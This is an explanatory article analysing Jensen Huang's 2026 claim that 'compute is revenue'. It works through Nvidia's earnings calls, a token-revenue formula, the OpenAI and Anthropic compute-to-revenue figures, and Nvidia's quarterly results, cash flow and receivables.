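# Jensen Huang's August 2026 claim that AI already pays and "compute is revenue"

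## What did Jensen Huang say, and what do his terms mean?

Nvidia is an American company that designs chips, networking equipment and software for artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang co-founded it and led it for 33 years. On 26 August 2026, while he was still chief executive, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, roughly double the figure of a year earlier, and held its usual conference call with stock analysts. In the press release and on the call, Huang argued that people already pay for the work AI does, that the companies selling this work make a profit on it, and that they would sell more if they had more equipment. He summarized this in the press release as "compute is revenue".

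In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) (Nvidia's fiscal year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar), the finance chief, Colette Kress, put the 2026 capital expenditure of the five largest cloud companies at nearly $800 billion, and the 2027 figure at $1.3 trillion. Capital expenditure is spending on things a company will use for years, such as chips and buildings. If Huang is right that more computing capacity reliably brings in more income, this is ordinary investment on a very large scale. Otherwise, someone will be left with a large number of ageing chips that don't earn enough to justify the spending. Huang's company sells the chips, so his statement needs checking and is weak evidence on its own.

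### The press release

Huang's statement appears near the top of the results release from NVIDIA (2026). He said AI has reached an "inflection point" and is "doing useful work", and added, "Its tokens are productive and profitable. Now, compute is revenue." The eight-sentence statement ends by promoting Vera Rubin, the company's newest generation of hardware.

*Compute* here means computing capacity for AI. People in the industry measure it in chips, hours of chip time, or the electric power a data center draws. Kress, for instance, expected the newer cloud companies that buy from Nvidia to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts of it.

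A *token* is a small chunk of text or other data that a model takes in or puts out, often a word or part of one. Sellers of AI mostly charge by the token, much as power companies charge by the kilowatt-hour. Huang calls a data center built to produce tokens an "AI factory". In NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 25 February, he described each token as "dollarized", meaning that it has a price.

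The two adjectives in Huang's August statement apply to different groups. In February, he had called the tokens "productive for customers and profitable for the cloud service providers", meaning that the buyer gets something useful and the seller makes money. He did not say in August which of the seller's costs "profitable" takes into account. A seller can charge more for a token than the chip time and electricity behind it cost, and so have a positive gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold), but still lose money overall after paying for research, salaries and the next model.

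AI developers use compute in two ways. *Training* builds or improves a model and takes enormous capacity. *Inference* runs the finished model to answer requests, producing the tokens that customers buy. On the August call, Huang listed four phases of the work: preparing data, a first round of training, a second round, and then inference. Only inference brings in money directly, so "compute is revenue" can't be literally true of all compute. The capacity used for training earns nothing unless customers later want the resulting model. Huang worded the claim more carefully in February, when he told an analyst that "inference equals revenues now for our customers". Nvidia's chips can do both jobs, which is a selling point, but it also means that nobody can tell from a chip sale alone whether the chip will be used for training or inference.

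The February wording also shows that Huang means the revenue of Nvidia's customers, not what Nvidia itself earns by selling compute. A *hyperscaler* is one of the very few giant cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. A *neocloud* is a newer company, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, that mainly rents out AI chips. *Frontier labs*, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable models and get much of their computing capacity from these cloud companies. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), on 20 May, Kress said that Nvidia would support Anthropic's growth through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, CoreWeave and others. One chip can therefore bring in revenue for Nvidia, which sells it, then for a cloud company that rents it out, and then for a lab that uses it to produce tokens for sale. All of this revenue ultimately comes from the people who buy the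 tokens, or from investors who cover the shortfall.

Nvidia's accounts show only the first sale. Since May, the company has split its data center revenue into two roughly equal groups, hyperscalers and everyone else, with no separate line for the labs. On the May call, Huang confirmed to Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon that neoclouds are counted in the second group.

The rest of the August statement is about demand. Huang said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but now there was "a golden age of new AI labs and startups". He pointed to several frontier labs growing at once, plenty of open models (models whose files anyone can download and run), and the first real demand from robots and vehicles. His "golden age" is one of new companies that need Nvidia's products. Kelly (2026), in *‘Now, compute is revenue’* on the trade site ITPro, wrote more broadly that Huang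 claimed the whole AI industry was in the midst of a "golden age", under a headline about a "golden age" of AI. Kelly quoted Huang's full sentence a few paragraphs later. The difference is small but it matters, because many new AI companies are good for a chip seller whether or not they make money.

### The earnings call

The phrase "compute is revenue" does not appear in the transcript of the call that followed. Kress read the prepared remarks, and Huang only took questions, in looser language. Kress made a similar claim early in the call, describing the hyperscalers' good results as a sign that "more compute drives more revenue".

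Huang came closest to the slogan when Rasgon asked what lay behind Nvidia's forecast of about 70% growth in the next fiscal year. Huang said that when cloud companies install Nvidia's equipment, their revenues and earnings go up: "compute directly translates into increased revenues". This claim is better than the slogan because it is about cause and effect, and outsiders can at least try to check it against the cloud companies' published accounts. But he then described both the tokens that customers generate and the GPU hours that they rent out as "insanely profitable". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip for which Nvidia is best known.) Tokens and GPU hours are separate products, often with separate sellers. A neocloud can earn a good margin by renting chips to a lab that sells its tokens at a loss, at least for as long as investors keep funding the lab.

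Huang was more specific when Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether open models might take business from the frontier labs. He didn't think they would, and said the labs' sales were "skyrocketing", their margins were "fantastic", and only a lack of compute was holding them back. He gave no figures. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs by then, so he presumably knew more about their finances than the public did, but he also had a reason to speak well of them.

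Huang told Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley that agents explain why there is a shortage even with so much new capacity arriving. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that compiles code. As Huang described it in May, software around the model, called the "harness", manages memory and tools, and the agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of the job, each of which needs the model to do more inference. In February he said that an agent writing software can run for minutes or hours and use hundreds of thousands of tokens. In August he said that an agent needs "probably 15 to 100 times" the compute that a person uses with the same model, depending on the problem. He cited no measurement for this wide range, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent keeps running the model where a chatbot would stop and wait for the next question.

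In the last question of the afternoon, Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked how much further Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity could climb. Huang said buyers were happy to invest in assets that return their cost so quickly, and added that he had heard "the other day" that data centers costing $50 billion now did so in "less than a year". This is called the payback period, the time an investment takes to return its cost in cash. Huang did not say who had told him or which data centers they meant.

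### The exchange with Ben Reitzes

Late in the call, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked how recursive self-improvement and artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect demand. Recursive self-improvement means AI that improves itself, and Reitzes understood it to be going very well at Anthropic and OpenAI. AGI is a disputed term for AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Reitzes, OpenAI had said it could reach AGI by the end of the year.

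Huang answered that demand would "inflect further" and talked mostly about agents. He said that people had prompted most AI use until recently, but he believed agents had overtaken them in the past month. He pictured Nvidia's 40,000 or so employees working alongside 400,000 or 4 million agents that run around the clock.

He then played down both ideas. He said self-improvement already exists in a "coarse-grained" form, because an agent can update its file of written instructions after each task and do better the next time. People usually use the phrase to mean something much stronger, AI that does the research behind its own successors. He said of AGI that "we could say that we've already achieved" it for many tasks, and he called milestones like these "kind of senseless at this point".

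In their place he offered the industry three things that matter:

1. AI now does "productive and useful work".
2. AI generates "profitable tokens".
3. With more compute the industry could generate more of those profitable tokens, and the services that sell them would make more profit.

This, he said, was why everybody was "leaning in".

The page description of PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* (2026), a popular summary of the exchange, wrongly has Huang saying that AI is "not chasing some future intelligence milestone". PYMNTS, a trade site that covers payments and commerce, wrote those words, and they skew his meaning. Huang found the milestones senseless largely because he thought AI had already passed them in a lot of ordinary work, which is compatible with counting on further progress. He did not tell Reitzes that better AI was beside the point, and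 he expected demand to keep growing as agents spread.

### Where the slogan came from

Huang had been saying something like "compute is revenue" for at least six months. On the February call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America said that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure was close to $700 billion for the year, that many investors doubted it could keep rising, and that it was reducing cash flow at several of the companies. He asked how confident Huang was that the customers could keep spending.

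Huang said he was very confident, for a reason he called "very simple". He argued that without compute a company can't generate tokens, and without tokens it can't grow its revenue. "So in this new world of AI, compute equals revenues," he said. He returned to the line in answers to two other analysts on the call. Gerut (2026), reporting for Fortune that evening, presented it as another simple response from Huang to investors who think the spending race has gone too far. The next day Fortune (2026) called the phrase "an impactful comment".

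Huang's argument shows that compute is necessary for revenue, but saying that compute "equals" revenue implies that it is also sufficient. A bakery needs an oven to sell bread, but a second oven increases sales only if the first can't meet demand. On the February call, Huang said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in a year and that the company was "severely capacity constrained". In August, Kress said that every cloud Nvidia serves was fully using its Nvidia compute. The case therefore depends on these reports that demand exceeds capacity, which can change from one year to the next.

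In May, Reitzes asked Huang whether hyperscalers would keep raising their spending, and the slogan picked up a second half: "compute is revenues, compute is profit". Huang returned to the theme when he closed the call. AI could now do valuable work, he said, "Tokens are now profitable", and model makers were therefore racing to produce more of them. (His numbers on such occasions deserve some care. In the same answer to Reitzes he put hyperscale capital expenditure at $1 trillion "this year", although Kress had told the same audience shortly before that analysts expected it to pass that mark in 2027.)

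On 10 August NVIDIA (2026) announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. "In AI, compute is revenue", Huang said in the release, this time using the singular. He added that Nvidia's equipment can be passed between customers and operators and that software updates lengthen its useful life. NVIDIA repeated the sentence in a blog post about the deals. In February Huang had used the line to calm shareholders who worried about customers' budgets, but for lenders it bears on whether the equipment is good security for a loan. If the income depends on the machines rather than on whichever lab is renting them, they are decent security even when the lab is a young company with a weak balance sheet.

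Sixteen days later Huang put a "Now" in front of it, though he had said that before. The claim of profit, which the August release sets right beside the slogan, wasn't new either. Huang was already talking about "profitable tokens" in February, and by May he was treating profit as settled.

In August, Huang made the claim more prominent and broadened it. He had made it in February and May while talking to analysts, and he now put it in the written statement released with the results. In February he had credited the profit to the cloud companies, but he now vouched for the frontier labs' margins as well, which is harder to believe because the labs were still raising money on a huge scale. He also relayed the story of the one-year payback. When an analyst invited him to justify the spending by pointing to AGI, he used the claim in a new way, pointing to present profits instead.

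That makes the answer to Reitzes more useful than the slogan, because its three claims can fail separately. AI might do valuable work that its sellers provide below cost. Tokens might be profitable today only because compute is scarce, in which case the next few gigawatts would earn less than the last few. The evidence for the claims also comes from different places, namely the businesses that pay for AI, the accounts of the labs and cloud companies, and the change in prices as new capacity opens. On 12 November 2026, NVIDIA announced Huang's resignation as chief executive and named Kress to the job on an interim basis.

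## How is compute supposed to turn into revenue?

In Huang's argument, a data center's chips use electric power to run a model, the model produces tokens, and a company sells them.

### The formula

The chain comes down to one multiplication:

> yearly revenue = megawatts × tokens per second per megawatt × seconds in a year × share of capacity sold × price per token

Power is the first constraint because operators often struggle to get more of it. Huang told analysts on NVIDIA's August call that securing land, power and a building shell can require planning two or three years ahead. An operator with a fixed power supply can still grow by increasing its throughput per megawatt, the number of tokens it gets from each megawatt.

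Throughput depends partly on how fast users want their answers. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips must fetch the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory. Serving many users in one batch lets them share each fetch, which raises total output but makes each user wait longer. The same machine can make many slow tokens or fewer fast ones, and fast ones sell for more. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar said the fast mode of GPT-5.6 Sol costs twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed.

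A data center of 1,000 megawatts, or 1 gigawatt, uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each megawatt yields 1 million tokens per second, the site makes 1 billion tokens per second, or about 31.5 quadrillion a year. If the operator sells half of this capacity at $1 per million tokens, it takes in about $16 billion a year.

### Putting in real numbers

Those inputs are round numbers for illustration, and prices are the easiest to replace with real figures. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model to $0.20 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $1.20 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). The more expensive Terra cost $2 and $12. A customer who sends ten tokens for every one received would pay an average of $0.29 per million tokens on Luna and $2.91 on Terra, so $1 is a reasonable middle value.

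22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, assumed that Anthropic would average 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, keep 60% of it busy and sell half of that to customers. On those assumptions, only 30% of the capacity earns money directly.

Throughput is much harder to pin down. ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, described a chart that Nvidia showed at the Hot Chips conference in August, with the new Vera Rubin system near 60 million total tokens, presumably per second per megawatt. With that number in the formula and everything else unchanged, a single gigawatt would bring in about $950 billion a year, which is absurd. Most of the excess comes from counting total tokens. At every step of an agent's session, the model goes back over all the earlier tokens, and the total includes them again each time. Sellers charge very little for text that the model has already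 processed.

The table changes one input of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Revenue per year |
|---|---|
| No change | $15.8 billion |
| 2,000 megawatts instead of 1,000 | $31.5 billion |
| 30% of capacity sold instead of 50% | $9.5 billion |
| Luna's average price ($0.29) instead of $1 | $4.6 billion |
| Terra's average price ($2.91) instead of $1 | $45.9 billion |
| 10 million tokens per second per megawatt instead of 1 million | $158 billion |

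The result changes in proportion to each input, so it is only as reliable as the least reliable estimate. The last row also assumes that buyers would buy ten times as many tokens at the old price, and nobody knows whether they would.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate a lab's output from its revenue. The newsletter AI After Hours, in *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, divided each lab's annualized revenue in April 2026 by its estimated 2025 capacity, and got about $21 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and a little over $12 billion for OpenAI. If 30% of capacity is sold at $1 per million tokens, the chips would need to produce about 2.3 million tokens per second per megawatt for Anthropic and 1.3 million for OpenAI. The example is therefore of the right order of magnitude, although OpenAI also earns a lot from subscriptions, which are priced by the month rather than by the token. Dividing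 by older capacity also overstates both labs' revenue per gigawatt.

Estimates like these depend heavily on which computing capacity is counted. Tunguz (2026), in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, quoted an analyst who put Anthropic's revenue per megawatt as high as $50 million ($50 billion per gigawatt), against a compute cost of $10 million to $15 million. The analyst seems to have counted only the capacity that serves customers. Dividing revenue by all capacity, including what is used to train new models, gives a much lower figure.

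### When more compute means more revenue

An extra megawatt brings in extra revenue only if capacity is short, the price of a token exceeds the cost of running the chips, and buyers want the additional tokens at that price. The last condition may not hold even if the first does, because a lab that is turning customers away today may still have too few to fill a new site that costs tens of billions of dollars.

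The running cost is mostly electricity, maintenance and staff. It doesn't include the chips, because the owner has already paid for them. The owner has a reason to keep the machines on at any price above the running cost, so they can bring in revenue for years and still never earn back what they cost.

Kress described a severe shortage in August. She said customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's growth doubling in the next fiscal year, and that the company's own forecast of 70% was lower only because supply was limited. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that year. This is good evidence that Nvidia's customers want more chips, but weaker evidence of demand for tokens, because a cloud company that orders chips for 2027 is betting on what people will pay for tokens in 2027 and after.

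Compute brings in no revenue without customers, but a company that has committed to buying it still has to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.) Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the same filing, put the compute commitments at about $800 billion.

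### Cheaper tokens and more use

New capacity can also push prices down, because sellers who want to fill it have to attract work that wasn't worth doing at the old price. Revenue is price times quantity, so a price cut raises revenue only if use grows enough to outweigh the lower price. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, customers had to buy five times as many tokens to keep Luna's revenue where it was. For Terra, whose price OpenAI cut by 20%, they had to buy 1.25 times as many. Economists call demand *elastic* when a price cut increases use enough to raise revenue.

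Friar argued that it does respond: "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing." That's plausible, since a company that used to have a model check one contract in ten might now check all of them. But Friar wrote this the day after the price cut, too early for evidence on whether Luna's use had grown fivefold.

Kress said that Nvidia's newest hardware, Vera Rubin, delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation, Grace Blackwell Ultra, and cuts the cost of a token 35-fold. Nvidia's blog post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* puts "up to" in front of both figures. Nvidia measured this itself, with one open model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and one kind of work (recorded sessions of agents writing code). SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the test workload, had not yet reviewed the results.

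The 30-fold gain also depends on a very favorable point of comparison. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*, the systems were compared at about 160 tokens per second for each user, and Blackwell can't reach 180. A machine close to its maximum speed per user can serve few users at once, so its total output is tiny and the ratio becomes very large. On the Hot Chips chart, the gain starts at 10-fold and grows as replies get faster. CoreWeave's first test, on the older model DeepSeek-R1, also showed a 10-fold gain, as NVIDIA reported in July. In January, Huang had promised one-tenth the cost per token, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026). A 10-fold gain is probably the better estimate for ordinary traffic.

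The 35-fold cost reduction is harder to explain. If a megawatt of equipment makes 30 times as many tokens at the same cost as before, the cost per token falls 30-fold. But Kress also said that Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rises from about $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which would lower the reduction for Nvidia's equipment to about 19-fold. That estimate may be too low because some of the increase pays for additional products. Still, a 35-fold reduction would require each megawatt of equipment to cost less than before, and the blog post doesn't break down the costs.

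In the same post, Nvidia said that for a data center short of power, throughput per megawatt determines revenue and cost per token determines the profit margin. This holds if prices don't change. But Nvidia sells the same machines to all the competing clouds and labs. Once they all have the machines, competition should make them pass much of the saving on to buyers, and the extra revenue then has to come from extra use.

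This is where Huang's estimate that agents need 15 to 100 times the compute comes in. Suppose token prices fell by the full 35 times and the number of users stayed the same. If agents use 15 times as much as chat, then revenue would fall by more than half even if every user switched to them. If they use 100 times as much, revenue would hold steady once about a third of the users had switched. Huang's range is so wide that it covers both a collapse in revenue and a boom. Nvidia's blog post cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, that agents consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, which is the bottom of the range. (Tokens and compute aren't quite the same thing, since a larger model uses more compute for each token.)

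The number of tokens per task can also fall. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens by changing only the software around the model. Friar wrote that "customers do not buy tokens for their own sake". A customer who wants a contract reviewed will gladly pay for fewer tokens if a better tool can do the job with fewer.

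The labs' revenues rose steeply while the price of a given level of ability fell, so use has probably grown fast enough so far to make up for the lower prices. But customers would have to find a lot of new work for AI to use up a tenfold or thirtyfold jump in output per megawatt.

### Whose revenue?

Suppose a company pays Anthropic $1 for tokens. By Parekh's calculation, Anthropic spent about 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and most of its compute comes from cloud companies. If a cloud company receives the 48 cents as rent and spends 20 cents of it on Nvidia's chips, then Anthropic, the cloud company and Nvidia report a total of $1.68 in revenue, although the customer paid only $1. If the customer is a startup that sells a coding tool built on Anthropic's model, its own sales add to that total.

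Every company in a supply chain properly counts its full sales, so a baker's revenue includes money that goes to the miller. But it is a mistake to present the sum of those sales as the size of the AI market, or to treat Nvidia's sales as proof that people are paying for AI. Nvidia also books its revenue when it delivers the equipment, while the cloud company collects rent over the following years, so most of the token sales meant to pay for a quarter's chips haven't happened yet.

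A dispute over OpenAI's revenue showed how much the choice of layer matters. In August 2026, news outlets widely reported that the company's annualized revenue was $68 billion, but in October it told prospective investors that the total was approaching $50 billion. The larger figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's figures, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% and CoreWeave's fell 8% on the day the lower figure was reported, although no customer had stopped paying.

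The two labs account for such sales differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that when Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue, records the cloud provider's share as an expense and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of what Microsoft took in from selling OpenAI's models and didn't pay for the compute. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales.

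Much compute is never sold to customers. Epoch AI estimates that most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research and training. OpenAI runs a large free tier, which earns money only indirectly, through advertising, shopping and users who later subscribe. In the formula, these uses lower the share sold.

According to the newsletter The AI Corner, Dylan Patel, the analyst who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks Anthropic put most of its added compute into research for three months in a row while its existing capacity kept revenue growing. If that's right, the new compute wasn't what raised revenue in those months.

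### Does revenue follow compute?

The best-known evidence for the slogan comes from OpenAI, an Nvidia customer. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published in January, gives three years of OpenAI's revenue and compute figures. Revenue is annualized, meaning that the company scales up revenue from a recent period, such as a month, to a full year. The last column divides Friar's revenue figures by the compute figures.

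| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | over $10 billion |

Compute grew 9.5 times over the period and revenue about 10 times, which closely fits Friar's statement that revenue "directly tracks available compute".

The fit also rests on three points, which OpenAI chose and rounded. The 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so revenue per gigawatt could have been anywhere from $8 billion to $13 billion. Epoch AI thinks the capacity figures probably leave out the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, though OpenAI was earning a share of those sales. And annualized revenue at the end of a fast-growing year is much higher than the year's actual revenue. *Anthropic,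 Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, based on press reports of the accounts. The company's reported cloud bill that year was $16.3 billion, so revenue can rise in step with compute without covering its cost.

OpenAI does not appear to have extended the series. In April 2026 it sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim reviewed for *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The memo repeated the three capacity figures and compared them with OpenAI's estimates for Anthropic of 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

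Those estimates suggest that the ratio of revenue to compute isn't fixed. InterCapital, an investment firm, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May 2026. The December figure works out to about $6 billion per gigawatt. Even if Anthropic already had in May the full 4 gigawatts that OpenAI expected it to have by the end of the year, it was earning nearly $12 billion per gigawatt, and more if it had less capacity. The capacity estimates come from a rival that was trying to make Anthropic look small, but a moderate error wouldn't change the conclusion. Anthropic began 2026 earning much less per gigawatt than OpenAI and was well ahead by April, mostly because demand for its products had changed.

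Anthropic's filings provide another check, in dollars instead of gigawatts. According to Parekh, the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents about a year later. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high. In the third quarter, however, the ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 to 1.72, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Compute costs had risen by about three-quarters in three months and revenue by less than half. Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. The shortage that makes "compute is revenue" true for a lab also lets its suppliers charge more and keep a larger part of the gain.

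Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that compute causes revenue. OpenAI may have earned more because it had more capacity to sell, as Friar believes, but it may also have rented more capacity because it was selling more. Friar describes this too, writing that revenue funds "the next wave of compute" and that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears. If a company plans its capacity to match expected sales, the two will grow together whichever comes first. A better model can also raise both, by bringing in customers and persuading investors to pay for more data centers. Any two quantities that triple every year will look closely related on a chart.

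Friar wrote that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute. A good test would be cases where capacity changed for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a data center that opened six months late because of its grid connection. If revenue stalled and then jumped when the site opened, that would strongly support Friar's claim. OpenAI has published nothing so detailed, and Friar conceded that "at times, capacity leads usage", which means that some compute has sat unused until demand caught up.

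This seems to have happened again in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that put OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's plan. The report blamed this at least partly on customers' poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI's capacity in those two months isn't public, so these figures can't establish whether compute was limiting revenue. But if only a shortage of compute had been holding OpenAI back, a disappointing model would hardly have mattered, because other customers would have been waiting to take the capacity.

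## What do Nvidia's own results show, before and after Huang's resignation?

Nvidia reported quarterly results in August 2026, while Huang was in charge, and again on 17 November, five days after he resigned. The quarter reported in November ended on 25 October, so he ran the company throughout both quarters. The first results to include time after his departure will cover the three months to the end of January 2027.

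### The August report

In the three months to 26 July, NVIDIA's revenue was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. Data center sales made up $89.0 billion of that, up 117%. The gross margin was 75%, so every $100 of sales cost about $25 to produce. Net income, the profit after all costs and taxes, was $59.7 billion.

Part of that profit came from Nvidia's shares in other companies, including some of its customers. Gains on those shares added $7.8 billion before tax, down from $15.9 billion in the previous quarter. The smaller gain explains why net income rose only 2% between the two quarters while revenue rose 18%. Nvidia's adjusted profit, which excludes these gains, also rose 18%, from $45.5 billion to $54.0 billion.

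A 75% margin on such expensive equipment suggests that buyers badly want it and have few good alternatives, which fits the shortage Kress described on the August call. But at that margin, customers pay four times what the equipment costs to make, and they have to earn that back before they see any profit.

Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter with a margin of 74%, and warned that rising memory prices would reduce margins. For fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028, it forecast growth of about 70%, limited by supply. If supply is the limit, Nvidia's revenue depends on how fast its suppliers can make parts, and demand exceeds that revenue by an amount the accounts don't measure.

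### Why the cash fell behind

Nvidia books a sale on delivery, but the customer may pay weeks or months later. Until then, the unpaid bill counts as a *receivable*. Profit can therefore rise while less cash comes in, and the gap between profit and cash was large in the July quarter. Operating cash flow, the cash a company gets from running its business, fell from $50.3 billion in the previous quarter to $24.1 billion.

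Receivables rose by $22.3 billion, compared with $2.2 billion in the quarter before. The difference equals about three-quarters of the fall in cash flow. Nvidia also put $5.8 billion into inventories and $5.5 billion into prepayments and other assets.

Some of the fall looks seasonal, since cash flow also dropped between the same two quarters of 2025, from $27.4 billion to $15.4 billion. The largest reason then was a swing in accrued liabilities (bills a company owes but hasn't yet paid). The jump in receivables was new in 2026.

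Receivables normally grow with revenue. If customers had paid as quickly as in the spring, an 18% rise in revenue would have added about $7 billion to receivables. The other $15 billion or so must have come from slower payment or from deliveries late in the quarter. A bill sent a few days before the quarter ends is still unpaid on the closing date, even if the customer pays on time.

Lee (2026), in *엔비디아 3분기 실적 1,158억 달러, 외상은 왜 더 빨리 늘었나*, a Korean-language analysis of Nvidia's cash, relays the company's explanation, which includes both causes. Nvidia pointed to the timing of its Vera Rubin shipments and to longer payment terms in large contracts, spread over several quarters, with investment-grade customers. (Investment-grade companies are those that credit rating agencies consider unlikely to default.)

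This is a reasonable explanation, and it makes large unpaid bills less worrying. It's still a little odd that Nvidia lets its customers pay later, since a seller with more orders than it can fill can usually insist on prompt payment. Perhaps Nvidia accepted later payment in return for bigger and longer commitments. Either way, it is lending its customers the price of the chips for a few more weeks.

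Nvidia's free cash flow for the quarter was $21.3 billion. It returned about $26 billion to shareholders and spent $15.8 billion on shares in other companies. It covered the shortfall partly by borrowing $24.9 billion. It was in no danger of running out of cash. At the end of July it held $99 billion in cash and securities, although $43 billion of that was in listed shares that could lose value.

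### Did the cash come back?

For the three months to 25 October, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and well above its own forecast. Data center revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110%. Nearly all of the $65.3 billion in net income came from selling products this time, as earnings per share were almost the same under standard accounting rules ($2.70) as on Nvidia's adjusted basis ($2.68). Gross margin was little changed at 74.8%.

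The last row of the table shows customers' unpaid bills in days of revenue, a rough guide to how long Nvidia waits to be paid. Lee calculated this for three of the four quarters, and the April figure uses the same method.

| Quarter ending | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0bn | $81.6bn | $96.2bn | $115.8bn |
| Net income | $31.9bn | $58.3bn | $59.7bn | $65.3bn |
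| Operating cash flow | $23.8bn | $50.3bn | $24.1bn | $48.3bn |
| Receivables at end of quarter | $33.4bn | $40.7bn | $63.1bn | $81.0bn |
| Days of revenue unpaid | 53 | 45 | 60 | 64 |

Cash flow doubled to $48.3 billion, or 74% of net income, up from 40% in July and the same share as a year earlier. As Lee says, these figures don't support the idea that Nvidia's profits exist only on paper. But the company collected slightly less cash than in April, despite 42% more revenue.

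Receivables rose by another $18 billion. Revenue growth of 20% would account for about $13 billion of that if customers took as long to pay as in July. The other $5 billion came from slower payment or later deliveries, and is a third of the equivalent figure for the previous quarter.

Nvidia waited only about 45 days for payment in the April quarter, and the wait then jumped by two weeks in a single quarter. This doesn't fit Lee's claim that the wait lengthened all year, which rests on a table that leaves out the April quarter. The jump looks more like the result of a few very large contracts on new terms, or a burst of late shipments, than a general weakening among customers. If late shipments were the main cause, the wait should shorten once Vera Rubin is shipping steadily. If it stays above 60 days, the longer terms are probably permanent.

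Inventories are more reassuring. By Lee's figures they doubled in a year to $39.7 billion, but Nvidia's costs nearly doubled as well. The company held roughly 120 days' worth of goods and parts in October 2025, July 2026 and October 2026. If customers had started turning chips away, that figure would probably have risen.

### Who bought the chips?

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, breaks down the October quarter's data center revenue. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion. Everyone else, a group that Nvidia calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

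Those figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71%, and that the other group supplied more than half of the year's growth. That group's share of data center revenue rose from roughly 31% to 44%. The shift matters because hyperscalers can pay for chips out of large, profitable older businesses, such as advertising, online retail and office software, while neoclouds have no such business and often have to borrow. Nvidia doesn't say how much of the group's spending comes from neoclouds and how much from ordinary companies buying equipment for their own use. The two kinds of spending would be quite different evidence about demand.

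*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the new Vera Rubin hardware brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. That is a little under a fifth of data center revenue, about what Nvidia had predicted in August. These sales show that customers wanted the machines, but most customers had hardly begun to earn anything with them by the end of October.

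### The forecasts

For the quarter ending in January, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, without any sales of data center chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026), a Reuters report, put analysts' average estimate at $125.25 billion.

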